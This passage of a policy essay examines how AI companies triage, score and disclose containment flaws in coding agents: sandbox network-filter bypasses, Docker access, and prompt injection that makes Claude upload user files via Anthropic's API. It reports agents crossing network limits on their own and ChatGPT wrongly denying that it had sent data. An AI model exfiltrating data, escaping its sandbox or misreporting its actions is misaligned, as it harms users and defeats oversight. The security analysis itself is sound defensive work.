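| Codex | Unintended behavior that depends on the user's configuration | Bounty paid, but report marked informational and no CVE |
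| Gemini CLI | A risk already described in the documentation | Not treated as a bug |

OpenAI and Google both declined to call this a vulnerability, but their positions were quite different. OpenAI agreed that the agent shouldn't have been able to do this, and it paid the finder. Pillar's overview of the series is a little confusing because it marks the Docker issue as fixed in a single row for all three products, but it cites Cursor's advisory, and Lisichkin describes a fix only for Cursor.

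OpenAI argued that Codex blocks connections to local services like Docker's unless the user explicitly allows them. Lisichkin enabled general network access for the demonstration and doesn't mention a separate permission for Docker. OpenAI was describing its "current permissions model", so it may have tightened the rules after the test. Or it may have counted the general setting as permission. That would be hard to defend, because someone who turns on network access probably wants the agent to download packages and wouldn't expect it to gain control of their home directory.

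Cursor rated the flaw High even though its users also had to turn on network access before the attack would work. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7 and says the user must have Docker Desktop and one other tool installed. The scorer recorded that the attack depended on special conditions, which lowers the score. A flaw that requires an unusual configuration can therefore be less severe and still count as a vulnerability.

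Gemini CLI's answer has some merit because the danger is well known. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) points out that Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control its service. But this case also shows why Microsoft's rule about combinations is useful. Docker was working as intended, and the sandbox's failure to block it gave the agent free access to the user's files. Under Microsoft's rule, a team would rate the sandbox flaw by that final result. AI-Jail, a sandbox tool that had the same problem, turned Docker access off by default and added an explicit warning for users who turn it on.

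Pillar also found a flaw in the list of commands that Codex could run without approval. Cohen and colleagues report that OpenAI patched it and paid a bounty for a High-severity bug. OpenAI seems to have treated the Docker report differently mainly because the user had changed a setting.

### The developers' case

Fixes can break things that customers need. AWS rolled back its first repair, though it never said exactly why. Willison (2026) described an attack in which a website got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude's web-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetched. That probably made the tool safer, but it also made it worse at research. A developer may reasonably take months to find a less disruptive repair, or decide that none is worth making, while still admitting that the flaw exists.

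A user who turns off a protection after a clear warning has less reason to complain when it no longer protects them, and developers can't guarantee the safety of every combination of settings. This argument is strongest when the warning describes the actual consequence. For example, "Allow network access" is a poor warning for a setting that lets the agent change any file in the user's home directory.

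The best argument for classifying some findings as only defense in depth is that it preserves the incentive to add protections. If every new layer brought bounties, CVEs and urgent deadlines, a developer might add fewer layers, and its customers would be less safe. Microsoft, for example, has added many protections to Windows that it doesn't promise to repair whenever someone gets around them. An AI company that experiments with a new filter should likewise be able to say that the filter is imperfect.

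One argument for labeling layers in advance is that customers then know which ones not to depend on. If a developer announces an experimental filter as an extra, it hasn't broken a promise when somebody gets around it. But if it advertises isolation and calls the isolation an extra only after a report arrives, it has benefited from a promise it didn't keep.

### What it costs to lose a layer

Suppose an agent has three layers of protection: the model's resistance to planted text, an approval prompt, and a sandbox. If each layer fails independently in one attempt out of 10, all three fail together in one out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a finder discovers a hole that makes the sandbox useless against an attack, only two layers are left, and they fail together in one attempt out of 100.

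The remaining layers still stop 99% of attempts, but the customer's risk per attempt has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 63%.

Real layers often fail for the same reason, which makes both figures worse. Suppose each layer still fails one time in ten overall, but one attempt in 100 defeats every layer at once. In the other 99 attempts, each layer must fail one time in 11 for its overall rate to stay at one in ten. All three fail together in 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ = 0.0107 of attempts, and two fail together in 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)² = 0.0182.

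| Assumption | All three layers working | After losing one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One attempt in 100 defeats every layer | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |

In the second case, losing a layer less than doubles the risk, but that should be little comfort to a developer because the layers together were much weaker than they looked. With all three working, the customer already faced more than ten times the risk calculated by simple multiplication.

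The ChatGPT flaw shows how layers can fail together, because one false assumption about the sandbox disabled both the model's caution and the approval step. According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT treated its code environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't handle the leak as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about. The user saw no warning or request for approval. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not.

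#### How much is an approval prompt worth?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that one in ten is much too optimistic for this layer. But the 93% isn't a failure rate, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a perfectly attentive user would also approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a more recent figure of 97%, which has the same limitation.

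A better measure comes from an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers inserted dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that the testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier, which approves or blocks commands in place of the user, caught 89%. Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own computers, and Anthropic used the study to justify changing its product. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

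Putting these rates into the earlier example, and keeping one in ten for the model and the sandbox, gives:

| Who reviews the commands | Share of dangerous commands missed | All three layers fail | Model and reviewer fail, with no sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 86.4% | 1 in 116 | 1 in 12 |
| Auto mode | 11% | 1 in 909 | 1 in 91 |

The study measured only the share of dangerous commands missed, so the figures in the last two columns are illustrations, not estimates of real risk. They show that a user who approves almost everything adds very little protection. With such a user, the system is close to having only two layers, and only the sandbox doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

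Auto mode does much better, but Anthropic says it still misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. The company calls auto mode one layer of defense in depth "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

Developers have also removed other protections because they had a sandbox. Anthropic dropped most of Claude Code's permission prompts for this reason, and it provides a ready-made container so that the agent can run unattended. These decisions are sensible, given how little attention people pay to prompts. But a developer that has made one can't reasonably describe the sandbox as an extra layer, because the sandbox now replaces some of the protections it would have supplemented.

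### When the sandbox works and the data still leaves

In the hardest case, an attacker could steal data without bypassing the sandbox. By October 2025, Claude could run code with limited network access, and the default setting was "Package managers only". But the approved destinations also included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that planted text could make Claude upload a user's private data through that API to the attacker's account.

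The researcher reported this on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue that was explicitly out of scope. Embrace The Red objected to the decision: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Five days after closing the report, Anthropic said that such flaws were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup".

That distinction is helpful for most software, but it is less clear when the agent may be the adversary. The same post lists both the model itself and someone who plants text as possible attackers. The researcher proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would have worked against either attacker.

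Anthropic didn't close the path quickly. In January 2026, two days after the company released Cowork, PromptArmor demonstrated the same leak there in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* and said Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier report without fixing the problem. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response. Anthropic's eventual fix checks whose account the traffic belongs to, which is very close to the October suggestion.

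A triager could have reasonably argued for closing the report, because the filter was supposed to allow traffic to approved destinations, and it did. Microsoft similarly treats a bypass of Windows Defender Application Control as out of scope if it uses an application that the policy permits. That is fair when the customer writes the policy, because the customer can remove the application. But Anthropic had put its own API on Cowork's list of approved destinations, and Cowork couldn't function without it.

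Microsoft's rule about combinations is less helpful here than in the Docker case because it raises the rating of a flaw that combines with intended behavior but doesn't cover cases where every part behaved as intended. The first of Microsoft's two questions is more useful because it is about the "goal or intent" of a boundary. Here, the user's files reached a stranger, which Anthropic had aimed to prevent.

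Anthropic had also warned users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, that it's unfair to ask this of people who don't program. Anthropic's own reasoning about Cowork supports this objection. The company put the agent's code in a virtual machine partly because it didn't expect office workers to judge technical commands, so it would be odd to count those workers as the layer that catches a leak.

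### Three ways to recognize a boundary

These disputes suggest that whether a limit is a boundary depends on what the developer promised, what protection remains if the limit fails, and what users rely on it for.

| Case | What the developer promised | What remained after the failure | What users relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Sandbox mode | Complete isolation, until AWS changed the documentation | The limits of the role that the customer had assigned | Isolation strong enough for privileged roles |
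| Codex, ZDI-26-305 | A sandbox, though OpenAI said the flaw was outside the default product | The user's ordinary account permissions | Hard to tell without knowing which part was affected |
| Docker | Changes to files only in the project and temporary folders | Very little for files in the home directory | Protection for everything outside the project |
| Claude's approved destinations | "Package managers only", with a longer list in the documentation | The model's resistance and the user's attention | Private files staying private |

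The developer's promise is the easiest to check. It gives finders and customers fair notice, and it lets a developer add experimental layers without committing to repair them. But the developer writes the promise and can change it, as AWS did, so a triage team should use the wording that was public when the report arrived. A developer can say that anything unlisted is not a boundary only if it has published a list of boundaries, as Microsoft has.

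Asking what protections remain gets closer to the harm. It can reveal that the only layer left is one nobody promised to maintain. But the answer varies by customer, and the question tempts developers to count protections that barely work. A tired user and a model that usually refuses both offer some protection, though neither stopped the attack in the ChatGPT case. A team should count them only if they would plausibly stop the attack in the report.

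Reliance can be hard to determine, since some customers will expect perfect protection from anything called a sandbox. Microsoft sensibly counts only the expectations that its own communications have created. It has the clearest list of boundaries, but its severity ratings also include "security assurances", which are features it has told customers, "explicitly or implicitly", will protect them. Microsoft rates a shortcoming in one of these as Moderate and may publish an advisory about it.

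If the three tests disagree, the promise should usually take priority, because a developer that has told customers they can depend on a limit shouldn't get to argue about whether they needed it. The allowlist finding is therefore more than defense in depth, since the settings page says that sandboxed code can contact only two hosts. Without that promise, the team would have to ask what else stood between planted text and the customer's source code, which for an agent that runs without supervision might be only the model.

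Some findings, such as an escape from Vercel's inner container, are clearly only defense in depth. The escape qualifies because Vercel had said beforehand that this container wasn't a boundary, the virtual machine around it still holds, and customers have no reason to rely on the container for isolation.

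## What proof should a triage team ask for?

Even a team that treats the network filter in the allowlist report as a security boundary needs proof that the filter failed. Reports like this often mix a claim about the filter with a claim about the model. The first is that code inside the sandbox can contact a host the customer never listed, which a fixed script can usually prove every time it runs. The second is that an agent would do so, because of planted text or to finish a task. That is a matter of probability, so a single demonstration can't settle it.

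### Proving that a limit can be crossed

For the allowlist report, the finder needs to provide a script that contacts an unlisted host from inside the sandbox, the product's version and settings, and the host's record of the connection. The finder should also show that the filter was on, because a sandbox with open network access would produce the same record.

The script has to run where the agent's own commands run. A command that the user types into Claude Code would usually prove nothing, because it runs outside the sandbox. The finder can instead tell the agent to run the script. This is still a valid test even though the agent was following instructions, because the promise on the settings page covers sandboxed code regardless of who chose it.

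Some weaknesses can be exploited only when the timing is right, so a script might get through once in 500 tries. That result is still evidence of a weakness, as long as the finder reports the number of tries, because an agent can repeat an attempt as easily as a script can.

The proof doesn't require real data. Anthropic tells finders not to exploit a flaw more than is needed to prove it exists, and a dummy file in the finder's own account is enough to show that a file can leave the agent's environment. Engineers can later run the finder's script against the fix and every new release. A demonstration that depends on the model is less useful for this testing because it may stop working when the model changes, even if the flaw is still there.

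### When a team asks about the model instead

Suppose the triager replies that the script is artificial and asks the finder to show an agent using the hole without being told to. The finder runs the agent 20 times on ordinary tasks, the agent never tries an unlisted host, and the triager closes the report as theoretical. The filter is still broken. The next model may be more persistent, or a customer may set a task the agent can't finish within the limits.

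To meet the request, the finder may also have to talk the model into misbehaving, and the developer may then treat the report as a jailbreak and send it to another team. Meeting the request takes time too. AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first report within three days but took almost seven more weeks to get and reproduce the fuller demonstration it wanted.

Some reports do need evidence about the model. If a planted document gets an agent to email a private file with a tool it is allowed to use, no technical limit has failed, and the main evidence is how often the attack works. The finder should give the model's version, the planted text, the number of attempts including failures, and what counted as a success. Anthropic described its own phishing exercise roughly this way, reporting 24 leaks in 25 runs of one prompt.

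Evidence about the model can also help a team decide how quickly to fix a hole in a limit. But the team can collect that evidence itself after accepting the report, and it is better placed than the reporter because it has more computing power and can see which tasks customers give the agent.

### The thresholds in use

OpenAI accepts a report that planted text can hijack an agent only if the behavior is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". It states no minimum rate for other harmful actions by an agent. A report of an agent leaking a file unprompted in 1 run out of 100 could therefore qualify, while a report of planted text causing the same leak in 40 runs out of 100 would not.

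OpenAI also considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A broken network filter has an obvious fix, so a finder could submit the allowlist report under this clause without showing a success rate for the model.

Anthropic sets no rate, but its bounty policy requires finders to validate every flaw and supply a working proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the flaw is real. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports as Not Applicable if they come from automated scanners or were written by AI, which lowers the finder's reputation on HackerOne. A script that gets past the filter is clearly a working proof. But the policy doesn't define "theoretical", so a triager who thinks of the agent as the user's helper could apply the word to a flaw that no agent has exploited.

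GitHub tightened its rules in May 2026 and stated the requirement more helpfully: "Show us the boundary that can be crossed, not just that one theoretically exists." The allowlist script does this on its own by showing a security control failing. But GitHub also wants proof of concrete impact, and it considers prompt injection the user's responsibility if the user chose to give an AI tool the malicious content. Under rules like these, a finder could weaken the allowlist report by adding a malicious repository, because the triage team could then reply that the customer shouldn't have trusted the repository.

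### What a success rate means over many attempts

A 50% threshold lets triagers check a report with few attempts. If an attack works half the time, a triager has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five attempts. If it works 1% of the time, the triager needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. The threshold also screens out flukes, such as an odd response that the finder can't reproduce.

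An attack's success rate per attempt is a poor guide to danger because agents run so often. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Meets a 50% threshold? |
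|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | No |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | No |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | No |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Yes |

Only attempts in which the agent reads the planted text count, and these may be a small share of its work. Still, an attacker who plants text where 1,000 agents will read it can expect about 10 leaks at a success rate of 1%. OpenAI's threshold would exclude both that attack and one that caused 400 leaks among the same number of agents.

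Real attempts aren't always independent. On the benchmark that Anthropic cites, a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt rose to only 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. Independent attempts at 0.1% would give 9.5%, and learning should have pushed the result higher. Rounding may explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. Most of the risk may also be concentrated in a few scenarios. If 7% of scenarios held all of it, each attempt on those would succeed about 1.4% of the time, and 100 attempts would break into 76% of them, or 5.3% of all scenarios. A finder who tested only one scenario would then probably pick a safe one and fail however many times they tried.

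#### What a clean test rules out

If a developer responds to a report by testing its agent n times and finds no misbehavior, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Successes to expect at that rate in 10,000 runs |
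|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

(For 20 runs, 3/n gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.)

So the finder's 20 uneventful runs would be compatible with an agent that used the hole on one task in seven. A small test is much better at showing that a rate is high than that it is low. If the true rate in Anthropic's phishing exercise had been 80%, 24 or more leaks in 25 runs would have happened only about 3% of the time.

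Even 3,000 clean runs cover only the model, prompts and tasks in the test. An attacker can write different text, and a customer can set a harder task. A developer can use such a result to argue that a weakness is less urgent for now, but the result doesn't show that the filter works.

A fixed 50% threshold also requires a specified number of runs, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. In a test of 10 runs, an attack that works half the time would miss the threshold 38% of the time, and one that works only 30% of the time would meet it 15% of the time. Applying the threshold fairly would take many more runs, which would use up much of the time the threshold is meant to save.

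### The triage team's time

Developers have good reasons to insist on proof. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* estimates that a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, or about one senior engineer's full working time for those six months. Elastic closes most of the reports as informative or not applicable.

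Some reports waste far more than an hour. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company's engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce and resolve a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public program since 2017, or about 19%.

AI has made convincing reports easy to write, but many of the newer ones are correct. The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. By April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that such reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, the volume was about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend,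 so better tools probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounties does.

Good reports are harder on a small team than bad ones in one respect, because someone has to fix what they describe. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg calling the pressure on curl's security team "never-before seen". Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by October the team had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for one release, which it had moved forward because of a rather significant flaw. A triage team that reacts to the volume by assuming AI-written reports are false will miss flaws like that one.

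### How programs responded in 2026

LWN reported that curl added a question about AI use to its submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning them also failed because they could open new accounts. GitHub's rules allow AI tools as long as the finder has checked the result.

Most programs that changed their rules asked for stronger proof. Mozilla said in March that it wanted to spend less time "validating theoretical concerns" and more on confirmed vulnerabilities in Firefox. In the same month, Google's open-source software bounty program asked for better evidence, such as reproduction with Google's OSS-Fuzz testing tool. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described this as a ban on AI-generated reports, though the statement it quoted was about the quality of proof.

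The new standard evidently wasn't enough. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that program because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in early 2027. The pause should have little effect on reports about agents, because a separate AI program handles flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

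Other programs limited how much each person could send. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reported in August that Apple had capped the number of open reports. For reports from July 27, GitHub (2026) began to require a minimum HackerOne "signal", a measure of a finder's track record. People without one get up to four initial submissions. That should be enough for a newcomer with one well-documented hole in a sandbox, but it is a tighter limit for someone who studies agent behavior and finds several weaknesses at once, particularly if the triager closes the first few reports as model behavior.

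curl tried a complete break, accepting no vulnerability reports in July. The team feared an avalanche when it reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity. A month's break seems to have done curl little harm, but the maker of an agent that thousands of companies run unattended would be taking a bigger risk.

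Sophos points out that demanding more proof can put customers' data at risk. Bounty programs have traditionally told finders to stop as soon as they have some sign of a flaw, so that they don't touch that data, but a finder who must show real impact has to go further. Sophos suggests giving trusted researchers controlled ways to do this. The risk is smaller for a sandbox on the finder's own computer, where they can show the full effect using their own files.

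### Letting AI do the triage

Elastic has published one of the few measured results for AI triage. Its system, which runs on Claude, reads each report in eight stages and then has a separate AI reviewer challenge the conclusions. If the report seems worth testing, the system tries to reproduce the flaw in a temporary virtual machine. The process costs about $2 per report, and a person makes the final decision.

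On 764 past reports, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Agreement is a weak measure here because most reports to a bounty program are invalid. At curl, a system that rejected every report would agree with the human reviewers about 84% of the time. Elastic's mix of reports may be different, and its precision is more informative. On a sample of 300 reports, adjustments raised precision from 52% to 68%, so humans had rejected about a third of the reports that the improved system would have accepted. Elastic gives no overall figure for how often the system rejects valid reports, which is the more serious error for a containment weakness. HackerOne's AI also screens reports before they reach Elastic's system, so these results exclude any valid reports it screened out.

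Bug bounty platforms are also automating triage. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) reports that the platform HackenProof now triages 70% of submissions with no human and aims for 85% by the end of the year. Without an error rate, readers can't tell how many valid reports this process misses.

A system like Elastic's could easily misjudge the allowlist report. One of its main checks is whether the attacker "already has equivalent access", and the attackers it considers range from anonymous users to the owner of a cloud account. That list suits Elastic's products, but if an AI developer copied it without adding code running inside the sandbox as a possible attacker, the system would probably treat the user as the attacker and recommend rejection. Elastic's system also requires more evidence for kinds of report that its engineers have rarely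 accepted. If a developer had wrongly dismissed containment reports, the same method would require more evidence for the next one.

Elastic found that both people and AI tended to adopt the finder's description of a flaw. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of its system accepted that description without checking it. A report may also contain text meant to manipulate the AI that reads it, and a report about prompt injection may legitimately include such text. Elastic therefore doesn't let its AI post replies or have the password to its HackerOne account.

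Persuasive writing is less likely to mislead a team that reproduces the flaw. Elastic's system confirms about half of the flaws it tests, and many of the rest involve old versions or intended behavior. Sophos recommends that programs replay a finder's proof on a clean copy of the product before a person looks at it. The allowlist script suits this kind of test well because the unlisted host either receives a connection or doesn't.

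## When should a containment weakness be disclosed, and to whom?

Once a team has confirmed a flaw, it has to decide when to tell customers and any other companies with the same flaw. Whoever found the flaw faces a similar choice. Waiting gives the developer time to write a fix, but in the meantime customers rely on a limit that doesn't work.

### The usual deadlines

The people who find flaws set most disclosure deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard. If the developer fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer gets seven days. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, while the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) allows 120. ZDI shortens this to between 30 and 90 days when an earlier patch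 didn't fully fix the flaw.

Several organizations that look for software flaws have announced new disclosure rules since 2025. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the developer, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. The early notice is meant for companies that build on the affected software and will have to pass the fix on. OpenAI published rules in June 2025 for flaws it finds in other people's software, and these set no deadline by default. Anthropic gives other developers 90 days to fix flaws that Claude finds, then waits up to 45 more days before publishing the details.

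A disclosure deadline is partly a guess about how long a flaw will stay secret. With ordinary software, the main risk is that another person finds the flaw first. The agent itself may also find a containment weakness, and customers are running many copies of that agent in environments that have the weakness.

It is also unclear when the seven-day deadline should apply, because Project Zero wrote it with human attackers in mind. Suppose an agent crosses its network limit during ordinary work to fetch a missing package. Nobody has attacked the customer, but the agent has shown that it can find and use the flaw without help, and other customers run the same agent. The reason for hurrying is the same, so a developer should treat the agent's own use of a flaw as exploitation when setting the deadline.

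### The Claude Code network sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Like the product in the allowlist report, it lets users list the hosts that sandboxed commands may contact. Within six months, Anthropic had fixed two flaws that let those commands reach hosts not on the list.

The first flaw affected people who had chosen the strictest sandbox setting, which was supposed to block all outbound traffic but blocked none. Anthropic released a fix for Claude Code on November 26, after 37 days of exposure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits one researcher with the discovery, while *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) credits another, Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs. Both attributions have a basis, because someone else raised the problem on GitHub three days before Guan reported it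 to Anthropic.

This flaw did get a CVE, but Anthropic assigned it to sandbox-runtime, the open-source library behind Claude Code's sandbox. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused, saying, "The root cause is in the library." Claude Code's release notes described the change as a correction to how its proxy looked up domain names and didn't mention security.

The second flaw affected users whose list included a wildcard, an entry that approves every address under a domain. Guan reported it through HackerOne on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. Anthropic issued no CVE or advisory for the flaw, and Guan says the release notes didn't mention it. Guan published the research on May 20.

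Anthropic replied that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before the report arrived. SecurityWeek reports that the fix appeared in a public commit (a change to the source code) on March 27 and shipped in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. A spokesperson told Lyons that anyone can view the commit.

Guan accepts Anthropic's timeline but says that the hole remained until version 2.1.90, released in April. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons explains the discrepancy. Anyone who ran 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 should probably assume that those versions were still vulnerable. A one-line advisory from Anthropic could have clarified which version fixed the hole.

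#### Who needed to know?

Anthropic had good reason to close the report as a duplicate, because the dated commit shows that its engineers had a fix a week earlier. Finders usually have to trust a developer's claim about an internal finding, so this evidence is better than most.

The duplicate label, however, only determines whether to reward the finder, and Guan's objection is about the users. Someone with no sandbox knows they don't have protection, but "the user with a broken sandbox thinks they do." That user may have given the agent access to credentials or private code because they expected the network limit to stop that data from leaving.

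A public commit is a poor way to warn users, because few of them read the source code of a library their coding agent depends on, and attackers study such changes to learn what was wrong. In this case, the commit was public for four days before the fixed version shipped.

Users need an advisory even when a product updates itself, because an update does nothing about data that has already leaked. By Anthropic's dates, the second flaw was present for 162 days, and Guan advised affected users to treat that period as a possible leak. They would need to replace their credentials and check old network logs, which they will do only if someone tells them the dates and the affected settings. An agent could also have crossed the limit without any attacker knowing about the flaw, so it is only weakly reassuring that nobody had published it.

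Anthropic has some reason to stay quiet. Nobody has confirmed any exploitation, many users had no wildcard on their list, and software companies often fix flaws their own staff find without announcing each one. Users who receive too many notices also stop reading them. But a notice about a narrow problem can be short, and unaffected users can ignore it.

Anthropic has published such notices before. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) names Claude Code and describes a high-severity flaw, rated 7.1, that let it read a file and send out the contents without the usual approval prompt. Guan thinks a developer can reasonably decide not to issue a CVE but that "the advisory is a must". That seems a sensible minimum for any limit that users configure themselves.

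The second flaw did enter one public register, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) describes the case and notes that nobody had confirmed exploitation. But AI generated the entry's summary from press coverage, so it can't replace a list of affected versions.

### Which flaws reach the databases?

Anthropic's refusal to issue a second CVE for the first flaw follows normal practice. The CVE Program generally gives one identifier to a flaw in shared code, however many products include that code. But a security team searching for "Claude Code" may never see a record about sandbox-runtime. Naming Claude Code as an affected product in the same record would have helped without requiring a second identifier.

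The score also matters. The record for the first flaw gives it 1.8 out of 10 (Low), even though the sandbox enforced no network limit for those users. The similar flaw in the allowlist report scored between 5.5 and 7.7 when the team treated the agent as the attacker. The scores may come from different versions of CVSS, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Until 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database often gave customers a second opinion. NIST, the agency that runs it, would add its own severity score and a structured list of affected products, a process it calls enrichment. In April 2026, NIST announced that it could no longer do this for every CVE because there were too many. It now gives priority to three groups:

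- flaws that CISA lists as actively exploited
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", a category from a 2021 executive order that includes operating systems, web browsers and virtual machine software

Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. Anyone can ask it to reconsider. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitting organization has supplied one.

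The notice doesn't single out AI tools. NIST prioritizes a flaw in a coding agent if a federal agency uses the agent or attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, but a flaw in a smaller open-source agent may get no priority. The Linux kernel that both agents run on is critical software, so NIST could enrich a kernel flaw quickly and take longer to enrich an equally serious flaw in the agent's own network filter.

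For many AI tools, the first score will therefore be the only one. Under the new policy, NIST wouldn't normally make a correction like the one that raised DeerFlow's sandbox escape from High to Critical. If a developer scores a flaw on the assumption that the user is the attacker, customers may now see only that score. Automated scanners may also miss the product if nobody has filled in the list of affected versions.

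### How long did the cases take?

For the Claude Code flaw and three earlier cases, the table counts days from the finder's report. The dates for the flaw that defeated Antigravity's Secure Mode come from *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* by danusminimus, who found it.

| Case | Reported | Days to decision | Days to fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
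| Claude Code, second flaw | April 3, 2026 | Closed as a duplicate; date not public | −3 (Anthropic's account) | 47 |
| AWS AgentCore | September 1, 2025 | 113 (change the documentation) | 61 (rolled back); 226 (path closed) | 196 |
| Codex, ZDI-26-305 | February 24, 2026 | 48 (out of scope) | No fix at publication | 63 |
| Antigravity file search | January 7, 2026 | 17 (accepted) | 52 | At least 78 |

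Google's handling of the Antigravity flaw is closest to the ordinary process. It accepted the report in 17 days, took another 35 to fix the flaw, and awarded a bounty on day 78. The finder gives no publication date for the account, but it includes the bounty, so it must have been published on day 78 or later.

OpenAI asked the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) for technical clarification on day 9 and got it on day 13, but didn't reject the report as out of scope until day 48. Scope seldom depends on whether a flaw can be reproduced, so OpenAI could probably have raised that objection much earlier. ZDI then published on day 63, about halfway through its usual 120 days. With no fix available, it could only suggest that users "restrict interaction with the product". That is drastic advice for someone who uses Codex every day, but without the advisory they wouldn't have known to consider limiting their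 use.

The AWS case is the only one in which a 90-day deadline would have forced earlier publication. BeyondTrust would have published on November 30, 2025, and customers who had relied on "complete isolation" would have learned of the problem 106 days sooner. But if AWS had taken just as long to close the path, it would have stayed open for 136 days after publication instead of 30. The pressure might well have made AWS close it sooner, though nobody can know by how much.

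Counting from the date of the report also leaves out any earlier exposure. In the Claude Code case, some users had gone more than five months with a limit that didn't work, but the case looks excellent by this measure because the fix came before the report. A developer that wants to learn from its own cases should also count the days from the release that introduced a flaw to the notice to customers.

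### Publishing before a fix exists

On October 12, 2026, the AI security startup AIR publicly disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter before Vercel had fixed it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could pass data through an approved server to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the second server, so its filter detected no violation.

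AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, called the flaw "a very hard leak to patch" and said Vercel needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. The flaw also seemed to be longstanding. Smalley doesn't say when AIR first contacted Vercel, so outsiders can't tell how long Vercel had to respond.

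A fixed disclosure deadline works badly for this kind of flaw. The approved server may belong to a third company and may be working as designed. Vercel can't change how that server behaves, and cutting off every server that might pass data on could make the sandbox useless for ordinary work. There might still be no good fix after 90 days.

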